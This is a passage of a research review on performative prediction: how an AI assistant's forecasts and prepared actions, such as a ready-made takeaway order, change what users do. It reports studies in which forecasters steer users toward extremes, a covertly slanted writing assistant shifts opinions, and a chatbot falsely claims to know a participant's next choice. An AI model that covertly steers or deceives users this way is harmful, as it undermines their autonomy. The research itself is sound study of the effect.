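Some people become less likely to do something when an assistant prepares it for them. Suppose another user orders on 60% of Fridays unaided but on only 30% when she finds the order prepared, perhaps because it makes her think about the price. With the same threshold of 50%, the assistant prepares the order if it forecasts 60%, and she orders on 30% of Fridays. If it forecasts 30%, it does not prepare the order, and she orders on 60%. No forecast equals the rate it produces, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 60% and 30% indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues give a starker example, in which the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least one half and always 1 if it is lower.

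The best single forecast for this user is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.30 and 0.33 for the alternating forecasts. But 50% isn't calibrated, because at that forecast the assistant leaves her alone and she orders on 60% of Fridays. So the performatively optimal forecast can differ clearly from the frequency recorded in the log.

An assistant can improve its calibration by varying its forecasts at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who randomizes can get arbitrarily close to calibration, however abruptly people respond. For this user, the assistant could forecast exactly 50% on two thirds of Fridays and slightly above 50% on the rest. She would then order on 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 50% of all Fridays. The assistant is right overall, but anyone who separated the two nearly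 identical forecasts would find both wrong.

Ordinary training can produce this mixture without anyone designing it. Suppose the assistant forecasts her average rate over the whole log, not just the latest batch. It prepares the order whenever that average is above 50%, which lowers the average, and otherwise leaves her alone, which raises it. The forecast ends up close to 50%, and the assistant prepares the order on about a third of Fridays. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this for "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random among the successive models from such an algorithm, the mixture is performatively stable, whatever the distribution map. Finding a single stable model can be impossible or computationally intractable when people respond strongly.

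That is reassuring about runaway loops, but it guarantees little about the quality of the forecasts. In an example of Perdomo's, the outcome's probability is one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A mixture of forecasts at and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, and someone looking at the data might conclude that the forecasts had no influence. Yet they explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their squared error of about 0.25 is the worst possible. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have reduced the error to 0.01 by moving the outcome's probability to within one point of the forecast. A developer therefore can't tell from calibration whether a forecast influenced anyone or was any use.

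### What happens if a developer minimizes performative risk

Retraining fits each new model to the latest data without accounting for how that model will change the next batch. A developer could instead minimize performative risk by choosing the forecast that will score best after people have responded to it. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects the forecasts and the people.

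Tsoy and colleagues study one yes-or-no outcome with a linear response. In the simplest version, the actual rate is $\alpha$ times the forecast plus $1-|\alpha|$ times the base rate, which is the rate without any influence from the forecast. People move towards the forecast if $\alpha$ is positive and away from it if $\alpha$ is negative. The paper measures the *bias*, which is how far the forecast is from the actual rate, and the *mean shift*, which is how far the actual rate is from the base rate. It compares the risk minimizer with a naive forecaster who repeats the last rate observed.

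The user who moves three tenths of the way towards the forecast fits this model, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and an unaided rate of 60%. The naive forecaster settles at 60%, with no bias, no shift and a Brier score of 0.24. By the formulas in the paper, the risk minimizer forecasts 67.5%, the user then orders on 62.25% of Fridays, and the score is 0.238. This forecast is more than five points too high, but it pushes her rate further from 50%, and the reduction in uncertainty lowers the score slightly more than the error raises it. With a stronger response, $\alpha = 0.5$, the risk minimizer forecasts 100%, she orders on 80% of Fridays, and the score falls to 0.20. The same procedure would push a user whose own rate is 40% towards never ordering, because it favours whichever extreme the user is already closer to.

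When people respond positively, the minimizer's forecasts stay biased in the long run, while the naive forecaster ends up with neither bias nor shift. When they respond negatively, the naive forecaster again ends up unbiased, but shifts people's behaviour more than the minimizer does. If developers update the model faster than people can react, a minimizer that optimizes only its next score gains nothing by steering. It starts to steer once later scores also count. In simulations where the learner wasn't given the strength of people's response, it estimated that strength by trying out forecasts and soon reached the values that the theory predicts.

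A biased forecast can still have good effects. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company forecasts how well its drug works, and the forecast strengthens the placebo effect. The forecast that minimizes risk overstates the benefit of an effective drug, which misleads anyone comparing drugs but also cures more patients.

Naive retraining may not be safe even when people respond positively. It finds the unaided rate here because the model assumes that a forecast equal to that rate has no effect. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast adds to people's own tendency instead. With an unaided rate of 60% and a response of 0.3 points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, retraining settles at 64.3%, and the performatively optimal forecast is 75%. Naive retraining alone can leave the takeaway user, whose response jumps, thirty points from her unaided rate. Tsoy and colleagues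 suggest that their results may carry over qualitatively where the response is weak, since any smooth response is then roughly linear, but a prepared order with a single button may not be a weak influence.

### Users who remember past suggestions

Everything so far assumes that the user responds only to the current forecast. But someone whose assistant has had a curry order ready every Friday for a year may keep ordering curry after the assistant stops preparing the order. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to cases where the response depends on the history of deployed models, so that even redeploying the same model can keep shifting the data. The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues describes this with a *transition map*, which takes the current model and the previous distribution of data and gives the next distribution. In this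 setting, a model and a distribution are stable together if the distribution no longer changes under that model and the model is the best fit for that distribution.

In one simple version from the survey, only part of the population responds to the current model at each step, and the rest stays as it was. For the takeaway user, this could mean that each month's order rate is 80% of last month's rate plus 20% of the rate she is heading for. That rate is 40% if the assistant leaves her alone and 70% if it prepares the order. The same two forecasts are stable, but her order rate now approaches one of them gradually.

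The retraining schedule, which has nothing to do with her tastes, can determine how often she ends up ordering. If she starts at 40% with a first forecast of 55%, which led to 70% before, she orders on 46% of Fridays in the first month and 50.8% in the second. If the developer retrains on the first month, the forecast falls below the threshold, the assistant stops preparing orders and she drifts back to 40%. If the developer waits and retrains on the second month, the forecast stays just above the threshold and her rate keeps rising towards 70%.

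Memory also makes the assistant's influence harder to measure. Suppose that after her rate has settled at 70%, the developer switches off the prepared order for a month to find out how often she orders without it. She orders on 64% of Fridays. The developer may conclude that the assistant raised her rate by six points, when it raised it by thirty. A model retrained on that month's data would start preparing orders again, and her rate wouldn't fall below 50% until the fifth month without them. Her "unaided" rate could therefore mean either how often she would order if the assistant prepared nothing this month or how often she would order if it had never prepared an order.

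*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes two types of feedback loop, both of which occur here. In an outcome feedback loop, a decision changes the result that later models train on, as when preparing a takeaway order leads the user to buy it. In an individual feedback loop, the decision changes the person's characteristics, as when repeated orders become a habit.

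Her habits will also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a new job or a partner who cooks. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mixture of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes on its own. The larger the part that doesn't respond, the more strongly the rest can respond before retraining becomes unstable. Similarly, in the takeaway case, if the assistant can't influence two thirds or more of her Fridays, preparing orders can't lift her overall rate above 50%, and retraining always returns to 40%. But the right forecast keeps changing. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the loss from retraining grows with the total distance the stable model moves, so retraining works well for a user who changes slowly and may work badly for one who changes abruptly.

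Farina and Perdomo show that their result on mixtures also holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models. But a stable mixture only guarantees that no fixed model would have fitted the resulting data better, and doesn't limit how far the deployed models moved the user.

Researchers have hardly studied how strongly real people respond to predictions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, which would require deploying many different models and observing what people did under each. Most experiments add an invented response to an existing dataset.

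## How seeing a prediction changes what a person chooses

Many experiments by psychologists and interface researchers on how people respond to suggestions and predictions point to two ways a forecast could bring about the intent it describes. It can reach the user while she is still deciding and take up attention she would have spent thinking of something else. Or she can come to believe that the assistant knows what she will do, and base her choice on that belief. A notification that reads "Curry tonight?" may have both effects.

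### Suggestions that arrive before the user has finished thinking

A browser's new-tab page is a very simple intent forecast. It shows icons for the sites a person visits most, on the assumption that she probably wants one of them, but she can ignore them and type any address. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2018), in *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing*, tested whether the icons affect where people go.

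For two months, eighty volunteers used a Firefox extension that replaced their new-tab page and recorded their browsing. Every five days the researchers could remotely switch the page between four versions: Firefox's usual selection (based on how often and how recently the person had visited each site), the most visited sites, the least visited sites, and a blank page. The volunteers knew that researchers would analyse their browsing, but not that anyone would alter the page.

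The 80 participants visited 15% more distinct websites on average with the blank page than with the usual one (the median increase was 12%), and none visited more with the usual page. Such a consistent result is surprising for data on everyday behaviour, and a replication would be welcome.

Bharadhwaj and Srivastava's proposed explanation is *part-set cueing*. When people try to recall a list of words they have learned, showing them some of the words makes them worse at remembering the others. Similarly, icons for email and news might make it harder to think of a blog that one reads once a month. Several details fit this explanation. The share of browsing that went to rarely visited sites was about 50% higher with the blank page. When people typed the address of such a site, nearly all the increase came from visits that began on the new-tab page rather than in tabs that were already open.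 About 80% of the change appeared in the first session after a switch, which seems too fast for a change in taste.

The result for the page of rarely visited sites fits this explanation less well. Its icons are also a partial list, so they should have made other sites harder to remember, but the page worked about as well as the blank one, even for typed visits to sites it didn't show. Perhaps only very familiar sites have that effect, or perhaps seeing half-forgotten sites puts people in the mood to explore. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate memory from motivation. In a follow-up with 42 of the volunteers, the effect of the blank page also kept growing over seven weeks, which looks more like an old habit wearing off than a memory effect.

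The effect was also small in absolute terms, at about 0.5% of all page visits. Most browsing is habitual, and the share of visits going to people's favourite sites hardly changed, so the icons did little to make the forecasts come true. They mainly reduced visits to sites that had no icon, and measuring the accuracy of the forecasts would not reveal that. A morning briefing that lists five tasks might similarly make a person less likely to do a sixth that it leaves out.

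### How slanted suggestions changed essays and opinions

A writing assistant that completes sentences also makes forecasts, since it suggests the words the writer may want next. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions can change opinions as well as text.

Researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which offered a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

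Independent judges then labelled each sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which psychologists would call small.

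Convenience explains some of the effect on the essays, because people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely. But people who spent four to six minutes also shifted, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Few noticed the assistant's slant, and even among participants whose own view its suggestions opposed, only 30% disagreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

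Jakesch and colleagues discuss three possible mechanisms. The assistant may have supplied new arguments, but that influence should have built up gradually, and the essays differed from the first sentence. People may have deferred to it as an expert, since most rated it as knowledgeable. Or they may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, as self-perception theory predicts for people without firm views. The experiment can't show which of these happened, or whether the attitudes lasted, because it measured them only in the same session.

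The study is also limited as evidence about intent forecasts because its assistant wasn't trying to guess what the writer wanted to say. When a participant argued firmly for one side, GPT-3 tended to follow, so the researchers had to insert a fresh instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep the model arguing for its assigned view. An ordinary assistant would more often push a writer further in the direction she had already taken. That would still influence her, but it is more like turning a vague wish for takeaway into an order than talking someone out of cooking.

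Later studies have extended these results. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites one that found attitude shifts across a range of social issues. It also cites an earlier paper by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, whose title states its result. That paper is closer to the self-fulfilling case because its suggestions were ordinary predictive text.

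### Reactive writing

Bhat and colleagues studied how writers think about suggestions as they write an essay. They had 19 people write about social media with a similarly slanted assistant, then immediately showed each person a replay of the session. The interviewer paused the replay at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. The researchers used these interviews to build a three-step model.

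The first is *attention capture*. Writers normally begin by pausing to search their memory for something to say, and the assistant showed a suggestion at each pause. One trained writer had stopped to compose the next thought when a sentence appeared: "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This writer began typing fast enough to prevent suggestions from appearing.

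In the next step, *agreement-governed inclusion*, the writer judges a finished sentence, which is easier than producing one. She considers whether she agrees with the suggestion instead of what she thinks about the subject. That standard is easy to meet, and several people accepted sentences because they were well written or didn't contradict anything they had planned to say. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two others read the suggestions carefully for the first few sentences, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

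In the last step, *post-hoc personalization*, writers make the accepted text their own. They shorten it, swap in words they use more often, or add an example from their own lives, but they usually keep its main idea. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt a need to explain why they had said it and wrote about personal experience. The resulting passage contains the writer's real memories and sincere opinions, but its main point came from the assistant.

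To see how common this was, Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. They used a language model to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction and global connectivity. A topic's frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the essay text. "Addiction and distraction", for instance, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text written with it.

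The pattern also held, more weakly, for text that people typed themselves. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared anywhere in her essay were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that she wrote about it in her own words were 1.65 times as high.

These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. GPT-3 continued what people had already typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

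The timings suggest that the assistant took up much of people's attention. On average, about 31% of their text came from its suggestions, but they finished only about 7.5% sooner. For nearly two minutes of a four-minute task, they had suggestions on their screens and weren't typing.

Rejected suggestions could also shape an essay. Two participants who disliked the favourable assistant's claims argued against them, so the suggestions determined their subject even though they rejected the text. A user's refusal therefore doesn't necessarily show that an assistant had no influence. If a user dismisses a curry order the assistant has prepared and chooses sushi instead, the log records a wrong forecast, but she may not have been thinking about takeaway until she saw the curry.

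Most of the writers felt in control throughout. One said they hadn't been influenced because they had turned down some of the suggestions. Another saw from the replay that the essay had drifted from a neutral position, and was comfortable with that because they could have undone any of it. Both were right that they could refuse or edit whatever the assistant suggested. But they didn't choose which ideas it suggested, and without it they would have had to come up with their own.

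Bhat and colleagues caution that they studied an extreme case, with a strongly slanted assistant that interrupted often. Neutral assistants seem likely to capture attention too, because that effect depends mostly on timing, but they may not shift opinions.

### Choosing as if the AI already knew

In all these experiments, people could see a suggestion. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) removed the suggestion and kept only the claim that an AI had made a prediction. They ran four studies with 1,305 people. The studies were based on Newcomb's paradox, which philosophers have argued about since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

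A participant sees two boxes and may take box B alone or both. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted she would take only B, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. She doesn't know what the AI predicted, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes.

| Her choice | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $3 | $0 |
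| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted, because the contents are already settled. This is *causal reasoning*. But if she thinks the AI is good at predicting her, she may notice that people who take only B tend to find $3 in it, while people who take both tend to find B empty. This is *evidential reasoning*, which treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. On that view, leaving the dollar behind can make sense. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning is right. Naito and Shirado study whether mentioning an AI moves people from one kind to the other, and they don't call leaving the dollar irrational.

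In the first study, with 200 people, 41% left the dollar when the researchers told them that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. The gap was larger in the second study, with 601 people, where 45% left the dollar with an AI and 15.3% did with a random generator. Some participants in the second study first talked with GPT-4.1, which asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck. The researchers had instructed it to finish by claiming to know what the participant would do next. The conversation made no detectable difference (42% left the dollar), so the label "AI" seems to have been enough. Across the two studies, the odds of leaving the dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device.

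No AI was predicting anything. In the first study, for example, the program always "predicted" that the participant would take only box B, so everyone who left the dollar gained nothing by doing so.

The third study used written scenarios. In one, a job candidate has finished her interviews with a company that makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already decided, and she must choose whether to accept an interview with another firm. The other scenarios involved a coupon for mobile data and an application for freelance work. The 303 participants gave up the extra option 10.6% of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when human experts had. Ordinary caution may explain some of this, since a candidate might worry that the company will hear about the other interview, whatever it has promised.

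### Why perceived authority matters

The results for human experts show that the effect isn't peculiar to AI. It seems to depend on whether people credit the predictor with some ability to foresee their choices. Participants in the second study guessed that the AI would match their choice about 62 times in 100, though the researchers had told them nothing about its accuracy. They guessed about 50 for the random generator. Human experts may have had more influence because some people don't accept AI in this role. One participant explained, "I would prefer human decisions, not AI."

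But belief in the predictor does not fully explain these choices. Within the AI groups, people who left the dollar and people who took it rated the AI's accuracy similarly. Evidential reasoning favours leaving the dollar only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, and the average rating was lower than that. Naito and Shirado propose a second factor, *internal coherence*, which is how far a person expects to act in the way she anticipates acting. However, they inferred it from the choices it was meant to explain and did not measure it separately.

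Some participants had other reasons. One expected the AI to predict a risk-averse choice, so they tried to do the opposite. If this person was right about the AI, box B was empty and they won nothing. Announcing a prediction therefore changed what people chose, but some of them were trying to outwit the AI rather than treating it as an oracle.

### A fixed forecast that became more accurate

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. It always predicted "only B" for half of them and "both" for the other half. Although the forecasts never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

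Only the group for whom the AI always predicted "both" improved. By the fifth round, 30.6% of them were still leaving the dollar, while the share in the other group stayed at around half.

Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is fair, because the forecasts caused the behaviour that made them more accurate. But people need not have believed the forecasts for this to happen. When the AI always predicted "both", box B was always empty, so anyone who took only B earned nothing that round. People may have learned to stop choosing an empty box. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy did rise, by about one point in 100 per round, but under evidential reasoning, more confidence in the AI is a reason to leave the dollar.

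The study had no random-generator group, because the researchers thought a random device couldn't convey a steady expectation about someone's behaviour. They point out that 30.6% is still about twice the 15.3% who left the dollar in the second study's random-generator group. That suggests some of the AI's influence survived repeated mistakes, but it compares people in their fifth round with people who played only once.

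Even if the cause was only learning about money, the result is a clear laboratory example of steering. The program learned nothing about anyone, but a developer who looked only at its rising accuracy might have concluded that it had. A personal assistant can produce a similar result by preparing the option it predicts, because the user then learns that this option is less trouble.

It is less clear how far the first three studies apply to assistants. An assistant's user normally sees the forecast, and no hidden payment depends on it. But she may have watched the assistant guess correctly for months, whereas the studies' participants had only a label to judge the predictor by. Naito and Shirado expect predictors with a proven record to have stronger effects, but they haven't tested this.

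### Mood forecasts in cycle-tracking apps

Menstrual cycle-tracking apps such as Flo and Clue forecast moods and symptoms as well as periods, and their users live with these personal predictions for years. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women who had used these apps, then used such apps and kept diaries themselves for eight weeks.

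A mood resembles a half-formed intent in that nobody else can check it. One participant said she noticed physical pain without help, but the app had made her more aware of mental symptoms. Another compared the forecasts to a horoscope. When the app told her she was ovulating, she expected to feel steadily worse for two weeks, and she said the expectation itself could "psyche me out". When a forecast didn't match how they felt, participants mostly questioned themselves, and only two expressed doubts about the prediction. One woman changed the dates of past periods so that the app's forecasts would fit her mood better.

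Not everyone gave in to the forecasts. Several participants mentioned other explanations for a bad day, such as the weather or a hangover, and one said she would do what she felt like regardless of the app's advice.

In the diaries, three of the four researchers described feeling what the app had predicted. One, who had used Flo for seven years, got headaches soon after reading that she might. She tried to tell which headaches the forecast had brought on and which she would have had anyway, but couldn't. Another had cramps about an hour after a forecast and thought the forecast had made her notice a sensation she would otherwise have missed. A third read that she would have an energetic day, had one, and wasn't sure what to make of it.

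These episodes could be placebo effects, correct forecasts or changes in attention. Cramps that start an hour after a forecast are consistent with all three, and no one hid any forecasts to see whether the symptoms came anyway. The researchers also acknowledge that they were primed to notice such effects, because they had analysed the interviews before starting their diaries. The study is good evidence that people experience forecasts as self-fulfilling, but it can't show how often they actually are.

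It does record one clear case of a forecast entering the data. One of the researchers felt anxious and intended to log "anxiety", but the app predicted "obsessive thoughts" and suggested that. She logged the suggestion because it seemed close enough and she preferred its more clinical tone. Her history then contained the app's term for her feeling, which the app could use in later predictions.

### When people predict their own behaviour

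One of the women Zhou and colleagues interviewed avoided the apps' predictions because she had already had the same trouble with predictions of her own. After tracking her moods with pen and paper, she began to think that she ought to feel a certain way at a certain point in her cycle.

Psychologists have studied a related phenomenon for decades, the *question-behaviour effect*, in which asking people whether they will do something changes how likely they are to do it. In one study, 26% of students who answered questions about their intention to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who were not asked.

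The effect in that example is larger than average. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests with nearly 55,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. It fell to 0.15 after they corrected for studies that had probably gone unpublished. As a rough conversion, if a question about Friday dinner had an effect of 0.24 on someone who orders takeaway on 40% of Fridays, she would then order on about 51% of them, or 47% with the corrected figure.

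The averages hide a good deal of variation:

- Questions that asked people to predict their behaviour had an effect of 0.29. Questions about what they intended had an effect of 0.12, which was not reliably different from zero. The gap between these two was not statistically significant either.
- The effect was 0.38 in laboratories but only 0.17 in the field.
- It was larger for easy and socially approved behaviour, and absent for risky or undesirable behaviour (−0.05).
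- It shrank as more time passed between the question and the behaviour.

Wood and colleagues also tested the main explanations and found little support for any of them. One theory holds that a question has more effect when the behaviour is easy to picture, but the studies where it was rated easier to picture had smaller effects. In a commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared the meta-analysis with their own review, which had reached a different conclusion, and judged the case for using such questions in public health "currently limited". Still, the introduction to *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

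Some proactive assistants will ask users about their plans before acting, which seems more respectful than guessing, but the question-behaviour effect suggests that asking can also influence what users do. If an assistant asks a user on Thursday, "Do you think you'll want takeaway tomorrow?", the question may slightly raise the chance that she orders one, so her answer doesn't reliably show what she would have done if she hadn't been asked. The effect is modest and varies with the type of behaviour, so a developer shouldn't assume that it applies to every question an assistant might ask.

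### Whether felt ownership can settle the matter

*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that a proactive assistant's suggestions made writers feel a story was less their own. The assistant infers what kind of help might be useful from how someone types, pauses and deletes, and prepares suggestions after 20 seconds without typing. It marks them with a small badge and leaves the writer to open them. Eleven people wrote one short story with this assistant and another with an ordinary chat assistant that they had to prompt. Their ratings of ownership didn't differ significantly between the two, and they felt that the proactive version let them express themselves better.

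One participant said, "I had the final say on the ideas and could steer the AI". Yoshida and colleagues propose that unsolicited suggestions may even protect a sense of ownership. A writer who has worked on a prompt may feel obliged to use the answer, but she has put no work into an unsolicited suggestion and can easily drop it. This is plausible, and it counts in favour of proactive assistants.

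The evidence for it is thin, however. With 11 people, a fairly large drop in ownership could go undetected. All of them were engineers at one technology company and frequent users of language models. The study compared the proactive assistant with prompted AI, so it doesn't show how either version compares with writing alone. Some participants were uncomfortable with the proactive assistant. One liked its suggestions about phrasing but felt that unsolicited ideas for the story's theme invaded their territory.

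Even a large study with the same result would leave open whether the suggestions had changed the stories. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could, in fact, reject or edit the suggestions. But they might not have written the same thing without them. Someone who already had the idea and someone who picked it up from the assistant can both sincerely feel that the finished essay is theirs. Similarly, a user who began to want the curry only when she saw the notification can sincerely call the order her own choice.

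Ratings of ownership are a poor measure of influence, because people don't reliably notice what has influenced them. In a second study by Yoshida and colleagues, for example, ten people tried two versions of the proactive assistant, only one of which used their typing behaviour to choose its suggestions. Most of them noticed no difference. Yet participants opened 20.5% of the inline suggestions from the version that used their typing behaviour and 7.4% from the other. The gap was large but, with so few people, not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ownership ratings can still warn a developer that people find an assistant intrusive, and they may matter a good deal to the separate question of what a feeling of control proves about autonomy.

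## Defaults, prepared actions and the evidence on nudging

When an assistant prepares or carries out the action it predicts, it rearranges the user's options. Behavioural scientists call how options are arranged and presented *choice architecture*. The *default* is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Setting a default is one kind of *nudge*, a change in choice architecture that alters behaviour without removing options or greatly changing the money or effort they require.

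A curry that arrives unless the user cancels it is strictly a default. A basket that is filled but not ordered is only partly a default, because no food comes if she ignores it. But once she picks up the phone to find dinner, the curry is already selected and any other meal takes extra work. Research on defaults therefore applies directly to executed actions and more loosely to prepared ones.

### Why people stay with a default

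*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three explanations from earlier research. The simplest is that keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read a default as an endorsement from whoever set it. One study the paper cites found that defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person or organization behind them. An assistant that has guessed well for months has probably earned some trust, and its default suggests something more personal, that the user would pick this option herself.

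The third explanation is endowment. People treat the default as something they already have, so they judge the alternatives by what they would give up, and losses tend to matter more to them than gains. For example, if "your usual" curry is already on its way, choosing soup means giving up the curry.

A 2003 experiment by Johnson and Goldstein shows how much a default can matter. People imagined that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82% chose to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

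Suppose an assistant had forecast that these people did not want to be donors. Without a default, only 21% declined, so the forecast would have been wrong about four times in five. When "not a donor" was the default, 58% kept it, so the same forecast would have been right more often than not. The opposite forecast would have been right for 79% of people without a default and 82% with "donor" as the default. So a default has the most room to change behaviour when the forecast behind it is wrong. However, the answers were hypothetical, and the group without a default had to choose, which is not quite the same as being left alone.

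Madrian and Shea's 2001 study of retirement saving is the standard example of a default's effect with real money. When a company enrolled new employees in its plan by default, 86% took part, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

### How much defaults vary

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out default, where the option takes effect unless the person declines it, with an opt-in default, where it takes effect only if she asks for it. That is the right comparison for an assistant that places orders by itself, because without the assistant, Friday's curry comes only if she orders it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In studies of yes-or-no choices, opt-out defaults raised uptake by 27 percentage points.

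The results varied widely. Forty-six of the 58 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of this variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold their consumer preferences less firmly. If so, a default should work well for a decision like dinner.

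To test the three explanations, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would involve each one. Designs that scored higher on endorsement or endowment had larger effects, but ease made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against ease, because the studies hardly varied how hard it was to opt out. Real institutions vary it a great deal, as when Chile replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarized statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* covers interventions that add friction as well as ones that remove it, and those that changed effort had the largest average effect, at 0.52. A one-tap order mainly changes effort, so this result is probably the better guide to its effect.

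### The dispute over nudges in general

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications on all kinds of nudges and found an average effect size of 0.43. They also found moderate *publication bias*, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. In a sensitivity analysis, they estimated that the true average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe.

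*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over many models of how publication bias might work, and the average effect fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

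The title of Maier and colleagues' paper, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", is stronger than some of its results. In the main analysis, an average effect of zero fitted the data about as well as a nonzero one. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one, which they call weak evidence. They found strong evidence that nudges that only provide information have no effect on average.

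Another way to avoid publication bias is to look at trials that were not selected for publication. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two large "nudge units", teams that test behavioural interventions for American government agencies. Nudges in trials published in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the nudge units' 126 trials, which included 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.

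Sample size helps explain the gap. According to the 2020 working paper by DellaVigna and Linos, the typical academic nudge reached 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than 6.3 points, while the typical government nudge reached about 10,000. If journals mostly print significant results, they print small studies mainly when the estimated effect is large, whether because the nudge was strong or because of luck. In the final version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

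Single studies also distort the academic average. The research blog Data Colada points to one in which telling shoppers that organic and regular bananas cost the same appeared to triple the organic share, from 25% to 76%, but the researchers had not randomly assigned shoppers to the two conditions. Without the paper that reported this study, the average drops from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

Later work mostly supports the sceptics about the average effect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training in decision skills, and found a corrected average of 0.063. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a review of 14 meta-analyses of nudging. The review found a corrected average indistinguishable from zero and no reliable way to predict which nudges would work. *No evidence that nonincentivized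 behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) found a corrected average of zero across 144 estimates. The subgroup of nudges kept an effect of about 0.17, but with only 11 estimates the plausible range ran from zero to 0.45.

### What survives for defaults

The sceptical results weaken the case for defaults less than the case for nudges in general. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their conclusion. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main comparison because the nudge units had tested only two, in a single trial. They expect defaults to have larger effects, and note that institutional constraints largely stop government teams from changing them. An assistant's developer does not face these constraints and can change defaults often.

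Maier and colleagues give no separate figure for defaults. They group them with changes in effort and in the range of options, in a broader category of "structure" nudges. The table shows what various estimates would mean for a user who orders a takeaway on 40% of Fridays unaided. The conversion from standard deviations is rough.

| Estimate | Average effect | Her order rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 70% |
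| All nudges, Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 | 59% |
| All nudges, corrected, Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | 42% |
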